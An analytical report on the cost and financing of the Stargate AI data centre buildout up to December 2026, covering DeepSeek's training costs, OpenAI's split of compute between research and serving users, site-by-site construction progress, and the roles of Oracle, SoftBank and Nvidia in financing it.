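Investors had to consider this within a week of the White House event. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. The Edge Malaysia reported DeepSeek's claim that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use, depending on the task. R1 also seemed to have cost very little to train.

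The well-known training cost of under $6 million was for V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Rival models had probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

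DeepSeek said in its report that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and experiments with designs and data. The figure also excluded the price of the chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, though BGR notes that nobody could confirm the number. Amodei estimated that the chips had cost about $1 billion, roughly 180 times the headline figure, and BGR quotes his conclusion that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different from US AI labs". Amodei runs a competitor and was calling for tighter controls on chip sales to China, but the omission he pointed to is large. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models took only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024.

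The V3 training run itself was cheap, but it used about as much compute as existing scaling formulas predict. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied those formulas and predicted 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its predicted cost was about half of DeepSeek's because it used a lower price per hour. V3 therefore fits the relation between compute and ability on which Altman's first principle rests. Amodei thought a model like V3 was about what falling costs should have produced by then.

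DeepSeek set off a selloff in AI stocks on Monday 27 January 2025. Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, and SoftBank's shares fell 8.3%. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* notes that AI shares had jumped the previous Wednesday on the Stargate news. It quotes Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, who said that if DeepSeek's method was as good as it looked, it could mean "less need for large-scale data centers".

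Altman praised DeepSeek's R1 for what it delivered at the price, but wrote that additional compute mattered more than ever to OpenAI's mission and that the world would want to use a lot of AI (Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025)). Later that week, he said OpenAI would need much more compute to improve its models and serve growing use (Bloomberg, 2025).

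Either Jacobsen or Altman could be right, depending on how much more AI people use as its price falls. If the price falls tenfold and people use five times as much, spending halves and Jacobsen is right. If they use 20 times as much, spending doubles and Altman is right.

OpenAI's later spending supports Altman's view. The company spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 on the compute that serves its users, according to documents shown to investors. Epoch AI's figures imply a total compute budget of roughly $17 billion for 2025, about half of it for serving users. Spending on serving users therefore more than quadrupled in a year, while the price of a given level of AI fell about tenfold. Some of the rise came from users moving to more demanding models, which also increases the need for computers.

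DeepSeek is stronger evidence against the idea that a large budget secures a lasting lead. If most of a leader's spending goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer can skip much of the search. Epoch AI makes this point about developers in general. It implies that the first AGI could be expensive and the second much cheaper.

### How OpenAI divides its compute

OpenAI uses only part of its compute to develop new models, because it also has to run existing ones for customers. Epoch AI worked out the split for 2024 from press reports of those investor documents. By its estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development and just under $2 billion on serving users. The research figure is partly a guess, because OpenAI spread its research costs over several years, which Epoch AI assumed to be two.

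| Year | Total compute spending | Research and development | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $7 billion | Nearly three quarters | Just over a quarter |
| 2025 | Roughly $17 billion | About half | About half |
| 2026 | About $50 billion committed | No estimate | No estimate |

If OpenAI still divides its compute evenly in 2026, it will spend about $25 billion on serving users, more than its entire 2025 compute budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year, which fits the commitment.

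Larger training runs do not explain this growth. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the company had far more computers by then. OpenAI produced a better model without a bigger final run, mainly by putting more effort into the reasoning methods applied after that run. Epoch AI expected training runs to start growing again, perhaps quickly, because so much new capacity was available.

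Under the log rule, each tenfold increase in a resource adds one step of progress, so halving the resource reduces progress by about 0.3 of a step, regardless of the starting amount. Giving half the computers to customers therefore does not slow research much, and it brings in money. The same arithmetic makes it hard to argue that OpenAI needed all 10 GW to reach AGI, since with 5 GW it would be only about 0.3 of a step behind.

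The division between research and use is becoming less clear, though. Reasoning models do better with more compute per answer, so running a model and improving it are partly the same activity. When an OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI in a day, the company is running models to build their successors. The *Compute Forecast*, published with the AI 2027 scenario in 2025, projected that by 2027 the leading developer would use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for generating training data, and only 5% to 10% for running the AI researchers. If this is right, a developer close to AGI will be short of compute for experiments even when it has plenty of automated researchers. That is the best technical reason to think a larger buildout would bring AGI sooner.

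Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a little more compute would have been enough to reach AGI, OpenAI could in principle have outbid other users for existing machines instead of building new ones. But many of those machines belonged to competitors or were already under contract, so they would have been expensive.

### Computers that arrive after AGI

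The sooner AGI arrives, the less of Stargate can help to create it. Suppose the partners spend the $500 billion evenly over four years from January 2025, and that 18 months pass between paying for computers and switching them on. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, only the computers paid for by the middle of 2026, about $180 billion worth, will be running. Nearly two thirds of the money will have come too late. If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, about $305 billion worth will be running and two fifths of the money will have come too late. The share that could contribute would be somewhat smaller in practice, since a developer needs the computers for months before a model is ready.

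This is awkward for anyone who justifies the whole plan by a forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2028, as several forecasters now do. Son's case was the most extreme. On one reading of his February 2025 forecast, AGI would arrive before October 2026. If the $500 billion were spent evenly, only about $30 billion of it would have been invested early enough to help.

OpenAI's capacity has grown faster than an even schedule suggests, tripling in both 2024 and 2025 to reach 1.9 GW across all its suppliers. If it kept tripling each year, it would pass 10 GW around the middle of 2027, though data centres do not follow trend lines as easily as prices do. OpenAI's own progress reports count secured capacity, which can include contracts for buildings that do not exist yet. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI described its January 2025 commitment as "securing" 10 GW by 2029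 and announced in 2026 that it had already passed that mark.

The usual answer to the timing problem is that once AGI exists, people will want millions of copies working at once, and each copy will need compute. On this view, a data centre that opens a year after AGI is not late, because its purpose is to run AGI.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world could run on the hardware that manufacturers can produce from 2025 to 2027. With the best current models, working day and night, the agents would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If OpenAI had 10% to 15% of that hardware and used all of it this way, its agents would match the hours of 14 million to 105 million people, though not necessarily the quality of their work.

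A finding from a year earlier weakens this answer. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, concluded that OpenAI already had enough compute to run tens of millions of digital workers, "but only on a narrow set of tasks". In October 2025, it lacked AI that could do more kinds of work. If an AGI needed no more compute to run than OpenAI's models did then, OpenAI could have run a very large workforce on the computers it had before most of Stargate existed. The first AGI will probably need a good deal more, as the best models usually do. But if the compute needed to run it then falls as quickly as it did for earlier models, the same computers will run several times as many copies a year later.

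So the answer works only if customers are willing to pay, as they were in 2026, and if demand grows faster than costs fall, which is the question DeepSeek raised. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. OpenAI gave the same reason for building beyond 10 GW.

The current shortage of compute could still become a surplus. Li and Bye calculate that the leading developers' revenues will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they keep growing fivefold a year. Just 20% of the planned compute would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion if it served paying customers at current prices. Prices will almost certainly fall before then, which would reduce that estimate, but the gap is wide enough that Li and Bye warn of a possible glut of agents. AGI could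 close the gap by doing work that current models cannot, so whether the later data centres pay for themselves depends heavily on whether the AGI forecast is right, even if they contribute nothing to AGI's arrival.

The case for speed is also stronger for land, power lines and buildings than for chips. As a rule of thumb, the structure accounts for a quarter of a data centre's cost and equipment for the rest, so Stargate's $500 billion would divide into about $125 billion for buildings and $375 billion for equipment. Land, power lines and buildings take years to prepare, so a company that expects AGI by 2029 has to start on them early. Chips lose value quickly and become cheaper every year, and a company can put off ordering many of them until it knows how many customers it has. Waiting is risky, however, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, limits how many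 chips manufacturers can make, and other buyers may take them first.

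## What had been built and who was paying by December 2026

By December 2026 the joint venture had still not built a data centre, but other companies had nearly finished a very large one for OpenAI at Abilene and had started on six more American sites. Stargate's defenders can therefore say, largely correctly, that construction went ahead without the venture. The January 2025 announcement gave SoftBank financial responsibility, but Oracle, Nvidia and a series of landlords and lenders now carry much of the risk.

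### Seven sites, one of them running

Announced totals for Stargate include a site's full planned capacity whether the site has only been named, has been leased or is under construction. In September 2025, the partners had nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). About 0.1 GW of computers was running at Abilene that month.

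Epoch AI publishes the most detailed outside estimates. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that large data centres are hard to hide because they need rows of massive chillers. Epoch AI's researchers therefore estimate a site's power from satellite images of the cooling equipment and check the result against permits and company statements.

Companies also report power capacity in two ways. IT power is what the computers draw, while total power includes cooling, lighting and everything else, and is usually 20% to 50% higher, according to Epoch AI. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists the campus in Shackelford County, Texas, at 1.4 GW of IT power, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey of the American sites, lists it at 2 GW of total power, so both figures are right.

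The table uses total power. Planned capacities for the first seven sites come from the April survey, and the other columns include later information where there is any.

| Site | Planned power | Running | Owner or developer of the buildings | Tenant | Owner of the computers | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.9 GW in September 2026, perhaps 1.2 GW by November | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Oracle | Oracle | Late 2026 |
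| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | None in July 2026 | Vantage | Oracle | Oracle | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | None in September 2026 | STACK | Oracle | Oracle | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | None in October 2026 | Vantage | Oracle | Oracle | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | None in June 2026 | Related Digital | Oracle | Oracle | Late 2028 |
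| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | None in July 2026 | SB Energy | OpenAI, since January 2026 | SoftBank | December 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | None in April 2026 | SoftBank and Foxconn | Not clear | SoftBank | Unknown |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 10 GW | None in August 2026 | SB Energy | OpenAI, since August 2026 | Not announced | 2028 to 2032 |
| Abilene expansion | 0.9 GW | None in April 2026 | Crusoe | Microsoft, after OpenAI withdrew in March 2026 | Not announced | Not announced |

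Without Pike County and the Abilene expansion, the sites total more than 9 GW. In April, Epoch AI found active development at all seven and judged that there was enough time to finish by 2029, but the sites it counted as active were at very different stages. At Lordstown, which is mainly a server factory, Epoch AI could see only some cleared land. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* describes two buildings with about half a roof each.

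### What happened at Abilene

Crusoe had the first two buildings working a year after it began building them, faster than any other project measured in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The later buildings took longer than planned. Permits gave March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth, but according to Cleanview they were still not online in June.

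Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates those two buildings slightly earlier, to late May, and estimates that the site then had 412 MW of IT power. On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI thinks the last two were running by 1 November, which would bring the total to 824 MW, but it extrapolated that date from the pace of the earlier buildings. On 20 November Oracle still described construction at the site as close to completion, so the estimate may be a little early.

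In April, Epoch AI counted four working buildings at Abilene, but a few days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is the capacity of two. Satellite images can show a finished roof but not whether the computers under it are running.

Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that Abilene also went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. Crusoe had built gas turbines on site to avoid a long wait for a grid connection. An empty data centre with a power supply usually costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, but Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, put the cost of Abilene at $19.2 billion, including the gas plants.

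Amazon reached a gigawatt before OpenAI, despite OpenAI's turbines. It did so in March 2026, using grid power at a site in Indiana that it built for Anthropic. In the same month OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW and chose to put the capacity elsewhere. OpenAI had originally gone to Abilene because Microsoft was too slow. Microsoft has now taken the extra 900 MW, which Crusoe is building next to OpenAI's site.

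Abilene has nevertheless served the purpose Altman gave for Stargate. Scott (2026) reports in the Foreign Policy Journal that OpenAI used the site to train Astra, the model that Brockman linked to the start of the AGI era. This is the best evidence that Stargate's computers have contributed to progress towards AGI, although work at Abilene began seven months before the joint venture existed.

### A schedule that runs to the end of the term

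Most of the other sites are due in the last quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the first of ten buildings will start operating in August 2027 and the last on 11 November 2028. These dates allow six months after construction for installing and testing the computers. If the last building were delayed by about ten more weeks, it would start operating after the presidential term ends.

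Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives 31 December 2028, three weeks before the term ends, as the date the Milam County site will reach a gigawatt. That date is deliberately cautious. Comparable sites have typically taken two to two and a half years, which would put the milestone at about the start of 2028.

Delays of a few months are common in the industry. *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, from Tom's Hardware, summarises a Financial Times report based on satellite analysis by SynMax. The Financial Times reported that projects for OpenAI, Microsoft and others would miss their deadlines by more than three months, which the companies denied.

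Electricity is the most likely cause of a long delay. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have carried gas to the Doña Ana campus. Environmental groups are also trying to slow the federal permit, and Cleanview writes that the project could be years late if they succeed. Wisconsin's regulator had not approved the power lines for the Port Washington site by October, so the site may miss its planned start in the second half of 2027, according to *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026) in the Russian trade publication ServerNews.

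To reach 10 GW by 20 January 2029, the builders would have to add nearly 9 GW in about 25 months, or 0.35 GW a month. Abilene's eight buildings came into service over about 13 months, at 0.09 GW a month. Working on several sites at once could make up the difference. But FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* (2026) forecasts only about 2.2 GW by the end of 2027, a figure that apparently leaves out most of the capacity OpenAI rents from other cloud companies. If that forecast is right, the builders would have to add nearly 8 GW in the final year.

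### Oracle's $300 billion customer

At Abilene, JPMorgan's $9.6 billion of loans depend on Oracle's 15-year lease, so if OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent and have no customer for its computers. Epoch AI estimates the whole site's capital cost at $31.2 billion. The loans and the owners' $5 billion of equity cover less than half of that, and most of the rest is presumably Oracle's equipment.

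Oracle has since taken on a much larger commitment. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* describes Oracle's July 2025 agreement with OpenAI as an investment of more than $300 billion to build 4.5 GW. Scott more clearly describes it as a $300 billion, five-year computing contract. Oracle spends money to supply the computers, and OpenAI then pays Oracle to use them.

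The contract averages $60 billion a year. That is more than Oracle's revenue of $57.4 billion in the year to May 2025, and about five times what ChatGPT was bringing in that autumn. If Oracle's leases at the newer sites are as long as the one at Abilene, they will outlast the OpenAI contract by ten years. Oracle would then need OpenAI to renew or another customer to replace it.

To pay for the buildout, Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares between June and August 2026. On 2 November it raised about $9.9 billion more from shares and $10.0 billion from bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The bonds pay between 7% and 8.65% interest. OpenAI had relied on Oracle because Oracle could borrow at lower rates than OpenAI could, but the rates on these bonds show that investors do not consider Oracle a very safe borrower.

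On 20 November Oracle said it had "all the funding we need" for the OpenAI contract. Its plan includes vendor financing, in which suppliers let it pay for equipment later. It also relies on customers to provide some of their own hardware and to pay for some computing in advance. Oracle says this financing is in place and that it needs no further agreement with suppliers. But even if Oracle can build the data centres, OpenAI may not be able to pay for them.

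Oracle forecasts that its operations will bring in more cash than it spends from the second half of its 2028 financial year, which begins in December 2027. It expects a surplus of at least $30 billion in the year to May 2029. Both forecasts depend heavily on OpenAI making its payments.

### SoftBank's several stakes in one company

SoftBank did not finance the Oracle sites, but it has a large part in the other two main sites. Its subsidiary SB Energy is building the Milam campus, and SoftBank will own the computers there. Epoch AI estimates the campus's total cost at $32.5 billion. SoftBank and OpenAI each put $500 million into SB Energy in January 2026. The company also raised $800 million from the investment firm Ares, according to OpenAI (2026).

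SoftBank also has its $30 billion investment in OpenAI shares, which are now among its largest assets. Borrowing against them would be risky because a lender could usually demand more security, or repayment, if their price fell. If OpenAI got into trouble, SoftBank could face that demand just as SB Energy lost rent from its main tenant and the computers at Milam lost their user.

SB Energy can reduce how much SoftBank has to fund by raising money from outsiders. Deutscher reported in August 2026 that SB Energy planned to sell shares to the public as early as September, at a valuation of up to $50 billion. Investors who buy the shares will take on some of the same dependence on OpenAI.

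### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

The Pike County deal shows OpenAI's credit problem most clearly. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing guarantees of about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease the campus. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), a Reuters summary whose headline is in Singapore dollars, adds that the guarantees would cover the lease and the debt but not the chips. Nvidia was also discussing financing for up to $350 billion of chip purchases.

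The agreement the companies announced on 17 August was smaller. OpenAI took a 20-year lease on about 8 GW of IT power. Nvidia put $1.5 billion into SB Energy and agreed to support the credit behind the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW, up to $105 billion. Nvidia also has an option on the other 3.75 GW. If it extended its support to the whole campus at the same rate, the limit would rise to almost $200 billion, closer to the figure in the July report.

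Nvidia's $105 billion commitment is a conditional guarantee, not a promise to spend that amount. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* quotes the terms from Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. The guarantee applies only to premises that are ready for use, which Nvidia expects from 2028, and only if OpenAI fails to pay or becomes insolvent and defaults. Nvidia would then pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and what the owner recovers from a new tenant or a sale.

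Suppose the guaranteed value of one phase is $20 billion, OpenAI defaults, and the owner finds a new tenant whose lease is worth $12 billion. Nvidia would then pay the $8 billion difference. Nvidia could also take over the lease, which might be attractive if it knew another AI company that needed the space.

OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays out, but Nvidia would most need that money if OpenAI were insolvent and unable to repay much. If OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen, Nvidia would probably be selling fewer chips just as it had to pay, and the owner would struggle to find a new tenant.

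Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) explains that SB Energy needed such help because a developer has to buy land, order turbines and put up buildings years before the computers bring in any revenue. Nvidia has in effect given OpenAI the support that Friar had suggested the federal government might provide. The federal government still has a role because it owns part of the site and controls the power supply. Japan is paying for the power under a trade deal.

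OpenAI's commitment is smaller than the size of the lease suggests. According to OpenAI (2026), it starts to pay only when completed capacity becomes available. The project also depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing that were not all in place. The first 800 MW is due in 2028 and the rest by 2032. In July Ohio's environmental agency found a water quality application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands and endangered species. SB Energy's partners plan about 9.2 GW of gas power, but only about 2 GW of it is in the permit process so far.

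### How money can go round in a circle

Scott notes that analysts worry about circular financing, in which chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers pay for one another's expansion. The Milam deal is a good example because the companies published most of its parts:

1. SoftBank buys OpenAI's shares.
2. OpenAI invests $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank company.
3. SB Energy builds a data centre and leases it to OpenAI.
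4. OpenAI pays rent to SB Energy.
5. SB Energy becomes a "major customer" of OpenAI and pays for ChatGPT and other services.

Money from SoftBank can pass through OpenAI to SB Energy and return to OpenAI as revenue. If SB Energy spent $20 million a year on OpenAI's products (the companies have not published the amount), OpenAI could report $20 million in annual sales. SB Energy could show lenders a tenant for 1.2 GW, and SoftBank could point to growth at two companies it partly owns, even if nobody outside these three companies had bought anything.

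These circular investments are small compared with the rent, however. At $50 billion per gigawatt, Milam would cost $60 billion, including about $15 billion for the buildings. Repaying $15 billion over 15 years at 7% interest would take about $1.6 billion a year. OpenAI's $500 million would cover less than four months of those payments. To keep paying for data centres for two decades, OpenAI needs money from customers or new investors.

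Nvidia's investment in SB Energy follows the same pattern on a larger scale, because the Ohio campus will use only Nvidia's AI computers. Nvidia's $1.5 billion stake is less than half a percent of the $350 billion of chip purchases it was discussing with OpenAI in July. Suppliers in other industries also lend to their customers, and the arrangement makes sense if the customers can eventually pay. But if fewer people than expected pay for AI, OpenAI, SB Energy, SoftBank, Oracle and Nvidia would now all suffer at once, and none of them could easily rescue the others.

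### The January 2025 promises after 22 months

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Begin deploying $100 billion "immediately" | The joint venture is known to have received only start-up money. Other companies had put $31 billion to $60 billion into Abilene and an unknown sum into unfinished sites |
| $500 billion in four years | Plans exceed it, but most of the spending is still to come |
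| 10 GW, which the partners added to the promise in September 2025 | About 1 GW running, about 8 GW at earlier stages, and the first 0.8 GW in Pike County due in 2028 |
| More than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately" | Not met immediately; possible over several years if suppliers count |

The range for Abilene comes from two cost estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion works out at $26 billion per gigawatt of total power. The partners' figures imply $50 billion per gigawatt, or $60 billion for Abilene's 1.2 GW. Even the higher estimate is well short of $100 billion after nearly two years. The companies have also paid for steel, turbines and foundations elsewhere, but nobody has published a total.

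Evidence from other sites supports the partners' higher figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Vantage's 2 GW campus in Shackelford County would cost $100 billion. Vantage's price is $25 billion, which presumably leaves out Oracle's computers and fits the rule that buildings make up a quarter of the total. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) gives a figure of $16 billion for the Michigan site, or 23% of the $70 billion that the same rate implies. The Ohio campus, at more than $500 billion for 10 GW, also matches. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene, Shackelford and Milam all come to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so they appear to be based on a formula rather than each site's accounts.

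Completing all seven sites would cost about $480 billion at the partners' rate but $250 billion at Epoch AI's. At the lower rate, the programme could come close to 10 GW, giving OpenAI the computers it wants, while spending half of the $500 billion that Son promised and Trump announced.

The jobs are harder to count. In September 2025 the partners expected up to 25,000 construction jobs at the five new sites, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. The forecast for Pike County is another 35,000 over six years, plus 2,500 permanent jobs. With the nearly 5,000 workers Crusoe expected at Abilene, the total is below 70,000, and many of these jobs will not start until after the term. OpenAI separately forecast more than 100,000 construction and operations jobs from its partnership with Oracle alone. Obando's report gives reason for caution about such totals, since the 1.4 GW campus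 in Michigan will employ around 700 union tradespeople.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, so by December companies that still needed to raise money found it harder to do so. Scott reports that investors were increasingly concerned about how cloud companies and chipmakers were paying for building programmes that routinely cost more than their operations brought in.

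A falling share price makes a data centre more expensive for its backers. If Oracle's share price had been a quarter lower when it sold 86 million shares on 2 November, it would have had to issue about 29 million more to raise the same amount. But Oracle has completed that sale, and if its funding is as complete as it says, the fall should not stop it from equipping its sites in 2027 and 2028, though the landlords who own the buildings must still arrange their own loans.

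SoftBank and SB Energy are more exposed. SoftBank borrows against its holdings, including its stake in Arm, so it can raise less when technology shares fall. SB Energy still has to finance the Ohio campus phase by phase. Nvidia's guarantee will help, but lenders will value it less if they worry about Nvidia's business.

OpenAI's finances matter most, because every site depends on its payments. It has said it will pay for the Ohio site with revenue and money raised from investors. If investors provide less, OpenAI will have to rely more on revenue and may have to delay or drop some sites, as it did with the Abilene expansion. The later phases in Ohio would be the easiest to postpone, since OpenAI owes no rent on unfinished buildings. Postponing them would hardly affect the total for January 2029, because only the first 800 MW in Ohio is due by then.
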